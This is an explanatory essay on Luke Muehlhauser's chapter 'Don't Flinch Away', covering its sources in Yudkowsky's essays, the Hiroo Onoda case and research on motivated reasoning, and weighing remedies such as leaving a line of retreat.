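# "Don't Flinch Away": Luke Muehlhauser's advice on facing uncomfortable conclusions about AI

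## The chapter, its book and the essays behind it

*Don't Flinch Away* is a short chapter of *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*, an online book about artificial intelligence that Luke Muehlhauser wrote while he ran a small research institute in Berkeley, California. People often turn away from an idea because it is unwelcome, usually without noticing, and Muehlhauser calls this flinching away. He offers readers two techniques for catching themselves doing it, because his next chapters discuss what machines far more intelligent than people could do to the world.

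A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise from human-level AI to superintelligence, driven by AI systems improving AI. The idea comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 about an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass anyone at every intellectual activity. Good reasoned that, since designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design machines better than itself, and those could do the same, until "the intelligence of man would be left far behind".

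### Muehlhauser and his book

Muehlhauser grew up as an evangelical Christian. In *My Own Story*, the first chapter of the book, he describes how he lost his faith and started a blog, Common Sense Atheism, to explain atheism. He had discovered that he had been strongly confident of things for which he had no evidence, some of them "total nonsense", and he wanted to know how a brain could go so wrong. He says he spent as much time on the blog criticising bad thinking among atheists as among believers.

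Around the middle of 2010, this interest led him to LessWrong, a website about reasoning founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI. Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning, mostly from 2006 to 2009, are known as the Sequences and appeared first on the blog Overcoming Bias, then on LessWrong. Muehlhauser came across Good's paragraph on LessWrong. He writes that it "ran me over like a train" because it followed from things he already believed. He spent a week looking for counterarguments, then accepted the idea as likely, so long as science kept advancing. After a month of reading almost everything by Yudkowsky, he applied to the Singularity Institute, quit his job in Los Angeles and moved to Berkeley. The institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. He was its executive director from 2011 to 2015, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research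 Institute*.

In that first chapter, he also describes how a hostile critic might see him, as a man who grew up expecting the return of Christ, lost that cosmic mission and went looking for another. Muehlhauser thinks this is not quite what happened, but he grants that parts of it are true and that facts about his psychology are some evidence about how far to trust him. He asks readers to take him with "a solid serving of salt".

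Muehlhauser has worked since 2015 for the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Its staff page *Luke Muehlhauser* lists him as managing director for AI governance and international policy. He took that title in 2026, when he handed over the American side of the work, according to Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026).

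The book began in 2011 as a series of web posts by Muehlhauser called *Facing the Singularity*. "Singularity" is an older and looser word for the same expected turning point. Readers reported typos and broken links on the *Facing the Intelligence Explosion discussion page*, which he set up on LessWrong. At one stage he withdrew a chapter because he was unhappy with it, then posted a new version. One reader found the chatty style much easier to read than his formal articles. Another disliked the opening announcement that "the human era will be over". The opening on the current *Contents* page omits those words but keeps the claim that the arrival of machines smarter than people will be the most important event in history.

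The book had its present title by the time the ebook came out in April 2013. According to MIRI's announcement, *Facing the Intelligence Explosion ebook* (2013), readers could pay what they wanted, and the proceeds went to MIRI's research. Muehlhauser's later description of the book is more personal than its opening. In *About*, a page he updated after moving to Open Philanthropy, he calls the book his attempt to explain why he came to take the idea seriously and what he thinks people can do to prepare.

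"Don't Flinch Away" is the tenth of fifteen chapters. The site's Swedish page for it, *Rygga inte tillbaka* (2011), has the text in English and is dated 29 December 2011. Five chapters on how to reason follow the memoir, with titles such as "Why Spock is Not Rational" and "Not Built to Think About AI", and then one on what the word "intelligence" means. In chapter 8, "Superstition in Retreat", Muehlhauser argues that AI is inevitable if scientific progress continues. In chapter 9, "Plenty of Room Above Us", he argues that AI can be much more intelligent than humans, and therefore more powerful. He then interrupts this argument with another lesson in reasoning, "Don't Flinch Away". He turns to the consequences in chapter 11, "No God to Save Us", and to the intelligence explosion itself in chapter 13. Readers therefore reach the warning against flinching when they have seen about half of the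 case.

### From Onoda to the cookie

The chapter opens with the story of Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese lieutenant in the jungle on the Philippine island of Lubang, who refused to believe that Japan had surrendered in 1945. He was in charge of three other soldiers. Aircraft dropped leaflets, then newspapers and letters from relatives, and friends called out over loudspeakers. The men found something suspicious in all of it. The other three surrendered or died one by one. Onoda held out until 1974, and later wrote in his memoir that he "felt like a fool".

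Muehlhauser contrasts Onoda with a "student of rationality", who changes her mind as soon as the evidence justifies it. She does this because true beliefs help her reach her goals, while false ones can lead to "thirty years of pooping in coconut shells". He attributes Onoda's stubbornness to military training that had made defeat unthinkable, but he uses Onoda mainly as a vivid example of something ordinary. He says people flinch away even without indoctrination, and calls this "a standard feature of human psychology", also known as "motivated cognition" or "rationalization".

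Muehlhauser next gives what he calls an extreme example, a creationist who accepts dubious evidence for his own side, is too sceptical of evidence against it, and never looks for the best opposing evidence. Muehlhauser says he has met creationists who had never heard of endogenous retroviruses, which are remnants of old viral infections in the DNA of humans and other animals. Many of these remnants are at the same places in the DNA of humans and other apes, which biologists consider strong evidence of common ancestry.

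Muehlhauser then writes that "most of us" do such things every week, in ways he hopes are less obvious and less damaging. In his examples, we respond to an uncomfortable truth by saying that it is better to suspend judgement, and we avoid the real weak points of our beliefs. We start from an opinion and find the arguments later, filter the evidence without knowing it, and rebut weak objections while leaving the strongest ones alone. All this is usually automatic, so it takes effort even to notice, and he jokes that chanting "Do not commit confirmation bias" is not enough.

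Muehlhauser recommends two things that might help. The first is to leave a line of retreat "before the battle", by picturing how one would live if the feared idea were true, and only then judging whether it is. He explains this with a long quotation recounting a conversation with a woman who believed in souls. He then cautions that one must still weigh the evidence fairly, and notes that he rejects some beliefs that scare him and accepts some that attract him. The second remedy is to name the flinch as it happens. When he catches himself recalling that sugar may not be so bad for people, he adds in his head that this could be motivated cognition, because he really wants the cookie. He then imagines the consequences of being wrong.

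At the end of the chapter, Muehlhauser warns, "We're about to talk about some heavy shit", and tells readers to look reality in the eye and not back down.

### Where the list of evasions comes from

The chapter's two footnotes are both about Onoda. Yudkowsky's name does not appear in the text, although the conversation about souls is his, and a reader who does not follow the link could easily take the "I" in that story for Muehlhauser. The chapter's sources are shown by hyperlinks on the *Facing the Intelligence Explosion* site, where almost every phrase in the list of evasions links to a LessWrong essay. All but one of those essays are by Yudkowsky.

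"It's better to suspend judgment" links to "A Case Study of Motivated Continuation", from 31 October 2007. The day before, Yudkowsky had asked his readers to choose between fifty years of torture for one person and a speck of dust in the eye for each of an unimaginably large number of people. Many of them criticised the question instead of answering it. In the essay he predicted that they had leaned towards one uncomfortable answer for a fraction of a second before they began to find fault with the dilemma. The summary that MinibearRex (2011), in *[SEQ RERUN] A Case Study of Motivated Continuation*, passed on to a later round of readers gives the blunter advice to grit your teeth and choose when every option is uncomfortable. One of those readers confirmed having flinched as predicted, but wrote that after much more thought the argument for torture still did not seem certain enough to act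 on.

Yudkowsky defines motivated continuation in a companion essay, *Motivated Stopping and Motivating Continuation*, on the site Read the Sequences. Someone with a hidden motive to reject the best option so far also has a hidden motive to ask for more evidence and put off the conclusion. His example is R. A. Fisher, a founder of modern statistics, who insisted that nobody had established a causal link between smoking and lung cancer. Fisher smoked, and tobacco firms paid him as a consultant, but Yudkowsky says only that "maybe" this was connected to his position. The essay also describes the opposite, motivated stopping, in which a person stops searching as soon as the answer is comfortable. Muehlhauser's list includes motivated continuation but not motivated stopping.

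The essay closest to Muehlhauser's chapter is *Avoiding Your Belief's Real Weak Points*, from 5 October 2007, which Read the Sequences also reprints. Yudkowsky begins with his great-grandmother's funeral. His grand-uncle, who had looked after her for years, told the mourners that God had called her back piece by piece: her memory, her speech and finally her smile. This puzzled Yudkowsky, who comes from an Orthodox Jewish family. Jewish theology, as he describes it, has God choosing every event, but the believers he knew thanked God for births and did not think about God when a child was stillborn. His grand-uncle had broken that unspoken rule, and left the religion not long afterwards.

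Yudkowsky then asks how educated people can doubt their faith and still keep it. He answers that they attack it only where they know they can defend it. A rabbi will gladly raise the conflict between seven days of creation and a universe 13.7 billion years old, because he has a clever explanation ready and feels stronger for giving it. He is much less likely to wonder, unprompted, about the God who killed the firstborn sons of Egypt, though he reads that story every year and celebrates Passover, which is named after it. Yudkowsky writes that people avoid the weak points in their faith for the same reason they avoid touching a red-hot burner, which is that it hurts. He thinks this avoidance is instinctive and owes little to training. People also tend to stop at the first comforting reply, without asking what a clever opponent would say to it.

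This is thin evidence. Yudkowsky relies on one funeral, his Orthodox upbringing and a conjecture about other people's minds, which he marks with "I suspect". He also admits that he could have predicted his grand-uncle's departure and did not, so the story fits the theory only in hindsight. Still, he identifies a problem that a plain list of biases would miss. Someone can be practised and sincere in self-criticism and still flinch, because the flinching happens earlier, when they choose which doubts to take up.

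He advises the doubter to close her eyes, grit her teeth and think about whatever hurts the most. Whenever she catches herself "flinching away from an objection", she should make herself think about it. "Stick a knife in your heart", he adds, and wiggle it. He also gives her some lines to repeat from the philosopher and psychologist Eugene Gendlin, who wrote that people can stand the truth because they are already living with it.

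Two of the linked essays are about the habit of starting from an opinion. In "The Bottom Line" (2007), Yudkowsky imagines two sealed boxes, one of which holds a diamond, and a clever arguer hired by the owner of one box. The arguer writes at the bottom of a page that the diamond is in his client's box, then fills the space above with every sign that favours this conclusion. Nothing he adds can make the conclusion more likely to be right, because that depends on why he wrote it, and he wrote it because he was paid to. "Rationalization", from the same week, argues that rationalization runs backward from a conclusion to whatever evidence suits it, whereas reasoning runs forward from evidence to a conclusion. Yudkowsky thinks the word "rationalization" is far too kind, and compares it to calling lying "truthization".

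The link on filtering evidence fits less well. In "Positive Bias: Look into the Dark" (2007), Yudkowsky retells an experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason, who gave people the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asked them to find the underlying rule by proposing other triplets. Most tried only triplets that obeyed the rule they had in mind, such as 4, 6, 8, and about a fifth found the real rule, any three numbers in ascending order. Flinching requires an unwelcome idea, but the participants had nothing to fear from the answer. Yudkowsky himself distinguishes their error from the wish to protect a belief, so the essay is about a faulty method and has little to do with flinching.

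"The Least Convenient Possible World" (2009), the link for the strongest opposing arguments, is the only essay in the list not by Yudkowsky. Scott Alexander wrote it under his LessWrong name, Yvain. He had asked a friend whether a doctor may kill one healthy traveller to save ten patients with the traveller's organs. The friend said no, since the patients' bodies would probably reject them. This answer was biologically sound but avoided the moral question, so Alexander asked him to suppose that everyone was compatible, and the friend declined to answer. Alexander advises readers to imagine the world in which their convenient objection fails and see whether their opinion changes, because if it doesn't, the objection was never their real reason.

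Another link, on the words "do things like this" at the head of the list, goes to "Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People" (2007). There Yudkowsky warns that people who learn the names of biases may use them only against arguments they already dislike, and end up reasoning worse than before. Muehlhauser does not restate the warning himself.

### An older command in a softer voice

Yudkowsky used the verb "flinch" before any of these essays, in "Twelve Virtues of Rationality" (2006). Under the virtue he calls relinquishment, he wrote, "Do not flinch from experiences that might destroy your beliefs." In the same passage, he describes an iron approaching the reader's face and says it is a mistake to fear it if it is cool or to be calm if it is hot. He treats the two errors as equal, and Muehlhauser briefly echoes this balance when he mentions frightening beliefs that he still rejects.

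Muehlhauser changed the tone more than anything else. Yudkowsky wrote "Twelve Virtues" as commandments, and in the "weak points" essay he tells readers to punch themselves in the solar plexus. Muehlhauser writes "most of us" and "we", assures readers that they need not be especially irrational to flinch, and admits to wanting a cookie. He also uses smaller examples, such as sugar and fire insurance instead of the slaughter of children and fifty years of torture, so readers can try the technique on them the same day.

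The application to AI is also Muehlhauser's, though it is briefer than the chapter's place in the book would suggest. He mentions AI only twice, after the Onoda story and in the closing lines, and both times he says only that readers will need the skill for what is coming. His examples of flinching are about a lost war, evolution, the soul and a snack, and none involves an idea about AI.

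## What flinching away is, and how it differs from justified doubt

Flinching away means turning away from an idea because it is unwelcome. Someone who rejects a frightening claim has not flinched if she would also have rejected a pleasant claim with equally weak support. People can flinch from ideas that turn out to be false, so being right does not prove that they judged the idea fairly.

The philosopher Carolina Flores makes a similar distinction in *Identity-protective reasoning* (2025). She counts reasoning as motivated only when a desire unrelated to truth affects how someone handles evidence, beyond the effects of what they already believe and whom they trust. If a friend says he came back from the Moon yesterday, Flores may think he is joking even though she has no stake in whether he went, because the claim is implausible given everything else she knows.

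### Four habits under one name

In Facing the Intelligence Explosion, Muehlhauser describes several habits of flinching away without distinguishing them. The most obvious is not looking at the evidence. His example is a creationist who never seeks out the best case for evolution. Such a person can weigh every fact he encounters fairly and still be flinching away, because he avoids most of the evidence.

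Weighing evidence unfairly is different, since one has to look at it first. According to Flores, people check unwelcome evidence harder than welcome evidence, so they find flaws in it that they would otherwise have missed. They also think up other explanations. A man who does not want to believe that humans are warming the climate may wonder about natural cycles or bias among the scientists. The flaws he finds may be real, and his final opinion may fit the evidence he has in mind quite well. Rereading his argument will therefore not show him the flinch, which happened when he chose what to check.

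Postponing a decision is sensible when you know what evidence you are waiting for and what you will do when it comes, as a patient waiting for a biopsy result does. A smoker who wants "more research" on lung cancer but cannot name a finding that would make him stop is flinching, because he has in practice decided to go on smoking.

People can test only for confirmation even when no unwelcome idea is involved, as Wason's 2, 4, 6 task shows. Suppose a participant guesses that the rule is "even numbers going up by two". She tries 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24, hears "yes" both times and grows confident. But both triplets also fit the real rule, which is any three ascending numbers. She needs to try a triplet that breaks her rule, such as 1, 2, 3. Her guess predicts a "no", so the "yes" would show her that the guess was too narrow.

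The psychologists Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha argued in 1987 that this way of testing is often sensible. If a guess is too broad, trying cases that fit it will soon produce a "no". The method fails in Wason's task because every case that fits the usual guess also fits the true rule. His participants needed a better procedure rather than more courage.

### How a mind could learn to flinch

In the essay on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky compares avoiding a painful thought to avoiding a red-hot burner. The comparison is puzzling because a cook can see a burner before touching it, but it seems a person would have to know what a painful thought was to avoid it, and so would already have had it.

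Scott Alexander's 2022 Astral Codex Ten post *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning* offers an explanation for why unpleasant sights don't usually teach people to stop seeing them. Reinforcement learning is learning by reward and punishment, in which you do more of what went better than expected and less of what went worse. If lions maul you in Lion Country, you should become less inclined to plan trips there. Seeing a lion is also unpleasant, but if your brain learned from this to stop seeing lions, you would soon be eaten. Alexander concludes that reward and punishment train the parts of the brain that choose actions, but mostly don't train the parts that recognise things.

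The problem arises with actions meant to find something out. Most people who glimpsed a yellowish blob at the edge of their vision would turn their heads to see whether it was a lion. But many people who suspect they are behind on their taxes dread opening the program they would use to find out, and so their finances get worse. Alexander guesses that thinking about taxes relies partly on trainable circuits. If it relied on them entirely, people could train themselves to believe they had paid, and a letter from the tax office wouldn't change their minds. Even if it were only 5% trainable, they could still learn not to check.

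On this account, the mind only has to learn that going near the pile of post feels bad; it doesn't have to know what the letter says. The theory therefore explains fairly well why people avoid looking. Alexander extends it to unfair weighing of evidence by arguing that deciding how much to change one's mind is also a kind of act, but this is less convincing.

He collected his readers' objections in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Motivated Reasoning And Reinforcement Learning*. One reader, Fox, thought he had misdescribed reinforcement learning, because a good learner compares the actions available in its current situation, and when a lion is nearby, seeing it and running is better than not seeing it. Others pointed to delay, since a mistake about a lion has consequences within seconds, a mistake about taxes may take years to have any, and a wrong political opinion may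 never have any for the person who holds it.

Alexander answered with the example of a man who checks the price of his Bitcoin every day and never sells. A green arrow pleases him and a red one hurts, and no later consequence ever corrects him, yet he does not start seeing red arrows as green. This is a good reply about eyesight, but it does less to rule out delay as the reason people flinch over taxes and politics, where they have more room to interpret what they see. Alexander calls his theory speculative. Gabriel, a commenter who had trained monkeys for neuroscience experiments, outlined some tests of a rival version but reported no results.

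Another reader preferred the usual evolutionary explanation, that people persuade others better when they have first persuaded themselves. *Why Motivated Reasoning?*, a post on GreaterWrong, describes a case that this explanation doesn't fit well. Someone playing a computer game at ten in the evening, with nobody else there to persuade, decides that going to bed half an hour late is not so bad.

### Onoda and the leaflets

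Hiroo Onoda is a harder case than Muehlhauser suggests. According to Trefalt's *Japanese Army Stragglers and Memories of the War in Japan, 1950–1975* (2003), he was an intelligence officer from the Nakano School, which taught guerrilla warfare and espionage. In Mike Dash History's *Final straggler* (2015), his last orders were to harass the enemy from the interior of Lubang and on no account to take his own life. He was promised that the army would come back for him, though "It may take three years, it may take five". Mike Dash History attributes this promise to his immediate superior, and InsideHook's *The Japanese Soldier Who Fought WWII for 30 Years Too Long* attributes it to his division commander. Either way, Onoda had been told to expect a long wait, and he knew that armies use propaganda.

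In October 1945, according to History Hit's *Hiroo Onoda*, Onoda saw his first leaflet announcing Japan's surrender and dismissed it as a fake. A later one carried a surrender order from General Yamashita, who had commanded the Japanese army in the Philippines. Onoda thought it was full of errors and concluded that the Americans had forged it.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the leaflets should have changed Onoda's mind. Suppose he began with odds of 1 to 20 that the war was over, a probability of about 5%, and that a leaflet like the ones he saw was 1.5 times as likely to appear if the war was over as if it was not. He would then multiply his odds by 1.5 for each independent leaflet. The probability would pass 50% at the eighth leaflet, and after ten the odds would be 1.5¹⁰ ÷ 20, or about 2.9 to 1, a probability of about 74%.

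But leaflets from one aircraft are hardly independent. If all ten are genuine or all ten are forged, the other nine add no evidence beyond the first. He multiplies by 1.5 only once, and the probability rises to about 7%. So a careful man could read ten leaflets and remain almost sure that the war was still on without having flinched.

To go further, Onoda needed a different kind of evidence, something the Americans could hardly fake. Evidence 20 times more likely in peacetime than in wartime would raise the 7% to 60%. Several possible examples reached him over the years. His brother Toshio came to the island in 1954, 1959 and 1972 and called to him through a loudspeaker. Onoda recalls in his memoir that he took the man for an impostor. From 1959, search parties left stacks of newspapers that included interviews with his friends and family. Barrett writes in *werner herzog prints the legend*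 that Onoda called the newspapers "poison candy" and told his last companion that the Americans had edited them. In 1965 the two men stole a transistor radio.

A few people with a printing press can fake a leaflet, but by then the forgery theory required a huge and pointless operation to fake years of newspapers, a brother and the radio news. Someone who reasonably distrusts a source should trust it more as the plot needed to explain it away grows, whereas someone who is flinching imagines a bigger plot. He also examines good news less closely than bad, avoids easy ways of checking, and cannot say beforehand what would convince him.

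Onoda could say what would make him surrender, but it was an order rather than evidence. Norio Suzuki, a young Japanese traveller, found him in February 1974. When Suzuki told him that the war was over, Onoda replied that it was not over for him. He agreed to surrender if his former superior, Yoshimi Taniguchi, ordered him to in person, which Taniguchi did on 9 March. Onoda already knew a good deal about the outside world, as Trefalt reports, and could discuss Shoichi Yokoi, the Japanese soldier whom villagers had discovered on Guam two years before.

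So Onoda may simply have been obeying orders. Yokoi's story shows that staying in the jungle is weak evidence of what a man believed. He knew by 1952 that the war had ended, but hid for another twenty years because he expected a court martial. Onoda had three companions. Yuichi Akatsu surrendered in 1950, Shoichi Shimada died from a gunshot in 1954, and Filipino police killed Kinshichi Kozuka in October 1972. Over those years the group killed about thirty islanders, whom Muehlhauser does not mention. HistoryNet describes one of them, a farmer named Emelio Viaña, whom they shot in 1961 as he drank his coffee beside his two young sons. Onoda therefore had more to fear than Yokoi, because these killings were murders if the war was over.

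Some people think Onoda knew Japan had lost the war. Tsuda Shin, who ghostwrote his memoir, later published a book about his doubts. In an extract in Searching For Onoda's *An Imaginary Hero*, a fundraising page for a translation, Tsuda recalls repeatedly asking about the defeat and getting answers "full of contradictions". Tsuda's son says that Onoda admitted to him that he had known. Trefalt, quoted in The Buzz's *Onoda, The Man Who Refused To Surrender*, suggests that Onoda may have found it easier to convince himself that he did not know. That would be a flinch, though from guilt as much as from defeat.

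Muehlhauser's explanation, that military training made defeat unthinkable, may still be partly true. But it fits the later years much better than the first leaflets, and nobody can now distinguish it from obedience or lying.

### Can experiments separate a wish from a prior belief?

Experimenters, unlike historians, can give the same evidence to people who hope for different things. Peter Ditto and David Lopez reported three experiments in *Motivated Skepticism* (1992). In the first, participants judged which of two students was more intelligent, and needed less information to decide against a dislikable student than in his favour.

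The other two experiments used a test for an enzyme deficiency that the experimenters had made up. Participants put saliva on a strip of paper and waited for it to change colour, but it never did. In one version, the experimenters had told some participants that an unchanged strip meant they were healthy, and others that it meant they had the deficiency. Across the two experiments, people with the bad result took longer to accept that the test had finished and were more likely to test again. They also thought of more things in their recent lives that might have affected the result, and rated the test as less accurate.

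This looks very much like flinching, and it showed in the participants' actions as well as their opinions. But people who feel well have reason to expect a clean result, so some of the extra checking could be ordinary caution about a surprise.

The problem is worse in politics. In a typical experiment, people find more fault with a study's methods when its conclusion does not suit their party. In *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (2020), Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand argue that many such designs cannot show that a motive caused the difference. Their paper reports no new experiment. Democrats and Republicans want different things to be true, but they also already believe different things, and it is reasonable to be suspicious of a study that contradicts much of what one has read before. Flores cites an earlier version of this worry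 without taking a side, though she thinks it overwhelmingly plausible that some reasoning is motivated.

The criticism also applies to the largest summary of the evidence, *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (2019), in which Ditto and colleagues pooled 51 experiments with more than 18,000 participants. People rated the same information more favourably when it supported their politics, with an average correlation of about 0.25, and liberals and conservatives differed very little. The pattern is clearly real, but Tappin and colleagues say such designs don't show how much of it comes from wishes and how much from prior beliefs.

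Michael Thaler avoided this problem in *The Fake News Effect* (2024). He asked Americans factual questions about politically charged subjects and had each person give a guess that they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. He then sent them a message, from a source that might be truthful or false, saying that the answer was higher or lower than their guess. Both messages were equally plausible to that person, so prior belief gave no reason to trust one more than the other. People still put more trust in messages that suited their party. This is better evidence for a motive than the older experiments provide, at least in politics.

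### When looking away might be reasonable

In *Making your explicit reasoning trustworthy*, Anna Salamon (2010) observes that people avoid some questions, such as "What if it's my fault?", because they fear an unpleasant answer, and others because they fear reaching an inaccurate one. For example, a woman may refuse to reconsider her rule against walking alone at night, in case a clever argument leads her into danger. Salamon says she hesitates over the argument that we live in a computer simulation because she is afraid of becoming disoriented. Her distinction complicates Muehlhauser's advice, because he writes as though flinching were always a mistake.

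She thinks this second fear has a basis, because many people have acted on elaborate theories and done worse than if they had followed habit. Her examples include early communists and Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber. One commenter replied that some of her cases, such as religious wars, show people putting ideals above their own interests, which has little to do with reasoning too much. Others agreed with her.

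Salamon does not recommend looking away. She compares reasoning to a friend who is often wrong but whose advice is harmless once you know his limits. But she admits in a footnote to her post that, according to some studies, people cannot discount bad advice in this way. If so, people who know they are easily persuaded might reasonably refuse to hear a brilliant argument for giving away their savings.

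People often find it hard to tell whether they fear a conclusion because it is unpleasant or because it may be inaccurate. Salamon's list of people who fear inaccurate conclusions includes believers who dare not question their religion in case they lose their faith and go to hell, but hell is also a very unpleasant prospect. A rule against listening to dangerous arguments protects false beliefs as well as true ones, and would have helped Onoda go on believing that the war hadn't ended. It is usually safer to hear the argument and wait before acting on it.

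Flores goes further and defends some motivated reasoning. She focuses on identity-protective reasoning, in which people handle evidence in ways that defend a group they belong to. Part of her argument is that a community gains from having some members who hold on to unpopular theories, so long as they share their evidence and give way when the case against them is strong enough. For example, when Barry Marshall and Robin Warren proposed that bacteria often cause stomach ulcers, the evidence of the time was against them, and other scientists ridiculed them.

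Flores also argues that bias can benefit the individual by correcting for a bias already in the evidence. In the nineteenth century, medical experts agreed that long-distance running was extremely dangerous for women. Since women were not allowed to enter races, hardly anyone could collect evidence to the contrary. A woman who took the existing evidence at face value would have believed the experts, but wanting to think well of her sex would have given her a reason to look for flaws in it.

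The obvious objection is that wishes are a poor guide to truth and that anyone can claim the evidence is rigged, as Onoda did and creationists do. Flores answers that her defence applies to marginalised groups, about whom the available evidence really is distorted, and only where people use sound methods and remain open to correction. These conditions narrow her defence considerably, but they do not help someone who is unsure whether she meets them. It would be better to work out how distorted the evidence is and adjust for exactly that much. Flores replies that this asks too much of ordinary people and that the distortion may be too well hidden for them to find.

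Even if Flores is right, her argument covers only one of the habits on Muehlhauser's list. The woman in her example reads the doctors' evidence more critically than a neutral person would. Flores does not extend the defence to people who ignore or avoid the evidence, because they never do the critical reading that could lead them to a more accurate view.

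## Three remedies and the evidence for them

Someone who avoids evidence altogether needs a way to make looking at it bearable. Yudkowsky proposed one in his essay *Leave a Line of Retreat* (Read the Sequences, 25 February 2008). The title comes from Sun Tzu, who advised generals to leave a surrounded enemy a way out. Yudkowsky thinks people should do the same for themselves, because a belief is easier to give up when they know what they would do without it.

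### Planning for the bad news

The method begins with admitting to yourself which idea scares you, or which one you are attached to. Yudkowsky thinks this is much easier than weighing the evidence fairly. You then assume the frightening idea is true, without listing reasons why it can't be, and work out in detail what you would do. You ask whether it is true only after you have done this. He hopes that imagining an unwelcome situation takes less courage than asking how likely it is, and that people will find the question of likelihood easier once they have imagined the situation.

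His example is losing a job. Suppose a worker hears that her company plans layoffs next month and cannot bear to think about it. Yudkowsky would have her calculate how long her savings will last, check the local job market and plan what to do next. If she has $12,000 and spends $2,000 a month, she has six months to find work. Planning doesn't change her chance of losing the job, but she can now estimate that chance without feeling that everything depends on the answer.

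People often misjudge how they would react, which makes the exercise harder than it sounds. Yudkowsky mentions believers who say that morality would be impossible without God. He argues that if they could picture how they would behave as atheists, they would see that they wouldn't kill babies. He also says that people who become quadriplegic are less sad six months later than they expected to be.

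Some retreats also need practical arrangements. A LessWrong commenter advised a religious man with doubts to set aside the question of God at first and decide whom he would tell if he stopped believing, and how he would make the best of a life built around his faith. The commenter also urged him to talk to his wife soon, while he still had only doubts to tell her about.

Yudkowsky says that picturing a frightening idea does not mean admitting that it is probably true, and that picturing a world that isn't real "will do no harm". The second claim is too confident. *Aiding Lay Decision Making Using a Cognitive Competencies Approach*, a review of ways to help people decide, cites research in which people who first imagined an outcome later judged it more likely than others did. Imagining an outcome brings related memories to mind and makes memories of other outcomes harder to recall. Someone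 who spends an evening planning for a disaster may end up more convinced that it will happen, without having learned anything new. A sensible precaution is to picture the other outcome in equal detail before weighing the evidence.

Yudkowsky has also described how a line of retreat changed his own thinking about AI. Until 2000, he wanted to build any superintelligence as fast as possible, because he assumed that it could only do good. In 2001 he added a contingency plan, which he called Friendly AI, for "the unlikely event that life turns out to be meaningless". Programmers would give the machine a morality instead of trusting it to find one. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, also on Read the Sequences, he recalls that the plan let him question his old view "without it signaling the end of the world". He could admit a 10% chance that he had been wrong, and later a 20% chance.

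But he now thinks he moved too slowly. He dropped his 1999 idea of a huge open-source project, but still wanted researchers to share everything and his institute to start coding as soon as it had the money. Each small change of opinion let him patch up his reasons for the old strategy. Admitting a single big "Oops!" might have made him rethink everything he had built on the assumption that AI could not be dangerous.

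This is one man's account of himself, and we can't know whether the plan hastened or delayed his doubts. But it does show a gap in the method, because a partial change in belief can require a complete change of plan. An engineer who raises her estimate of a bridge's chance of collapse from 1% to 20% still thinks it will probably stand, but she should close it to traffic today. So someone who uses a line of retreat should also list the plans that depended on the old belief and ask whether she would choose each one now.

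### Naming the flinch

People don't prepare a line of retreat for small decisions, such as whether to eat a cookie. Muehlhauser recommends naming the flinches that come in the middle of a decision, such as his excuse about sugar. In *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*, he compares this to pressing pause, which gives him time to become curious. He then imagines what could happen if he were wrong, such as gaining weight or having less energy, just as someone inclined to go without fire insurance would imagine a fire.

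None of this shows whether sugar is harmful. A motivated thought can still be true, so noticing one is a reason to check it, not to believe the opposite. Imagining how bad a mistake would be helps people decide how much to check, and a decision about a house deserves more checking than one about a biscuit. But it doesn't show how likely the mistake is, and people can mislead themselves by imagining only one kind of mistake. Someone who thinks only about the danger of being uninsured, for example, may spend too much on insurance.

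The technique works only on flinches that people can notice. Muehlhauser had a sentence about sugar in his head that he could label, but a creationist who has never looked for the best case for evolution may have nothing to label.

Naming the flinch can also become a ritual. In an essay on curiosity, Yudkowsky describes people who examine their beliefs out of duty. They think of an objection, answer it, feel responsible, and keep the belief. Someone could likewise say "motivated cognition" and still eat the cookie. Yudkowsky's check is that a person who is 70% sure of something should be about as ready to drop to 69% as to rise to 71%, because she isn't really inquiring if she already knows which way the inquiry will move her.

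### When the retreat leads to a worse life

One reader of the book tried to follow its advice and found that it made things worse. On the *Facing the Intelligence Explosion discussion page*, this reader admitted to "a strong impulse to flinch away" from the idea that superintelligence might be close. If it were true, the reader would feel obliged to put "all possible resources" into the problem and to abandon both personal interests and charitable work that seemed important. The reader would then enjoy life less and do less of the good they cared about, a prospect the comment calls "not very reassuring".

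This is a serious objection because the reader had done what Muehlhauser asks, naming the flinch and looking for a retreat. Yudkowsky's reassurance that people get over things doesn't answer it. Someone may get used to being poor or disabled, but the reader was worried about a duty, which would remain even after they got used to it.

Yudkowsky met a similar difficulty in 2008, while arguing with the economist Robin Hanson about whether one AI could suddenly overtake all its rivals. He asked what Hanson would do if it could. Hanson thought this would mean total war and replied that he would fight to make his own side win. Yudkowsky said this was "not much of a Line of Retreat" and compared it to a believer's plan to live without God by ignoring the void in his heart. He thought Hanson should look for a way to avoid the war, perhaps by slowing AI down, and conclude that he had no retreat only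 if he searched for loopholes and found none.

Anna Salamon turned this search into a method in a 2016 essay. She had written earlier about people who avoid a question because they fear an inaccurate answer, and she now suspected that many flinches, perhaps most, protect something worthwhile. She tells of a small girl who wants to be a writer and shows her teacher a story. The teacher points out that she has misspelled "ocean" as "oshun". The girl bursts into tears and hides in a closet, repeating that she did not misspell it and that she can be a writer.

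The girl is treating separate questions as one, which Salamon calls a bucket error. If she forces herself to face the truth about her spelling, she may also conclude that she must give up writing, which would be a much worse mistake. Salamon used to disapprove of her own flinches and force herself to think about whatever hurt, but she stopped because of the damage a bucket error could do.

One of her readers put the story into logical form. Let P be "I misspelled 'ocean'" and Q be "I can't be a writer". The girl believes that P implies Q, and she cannot accept Q, so she denies P. Her logic is valid, because if P implies Q and Q is false, P must be false. But a dictionary confirms P, and almost nothing supports the belief that P implies Q, so she should have rejected that belief instead. Another reader preferred to split the implication into two steps, from the misspelling to being unable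 to write, and from there to being unable to be a writer, because each step can then be questioned separately.

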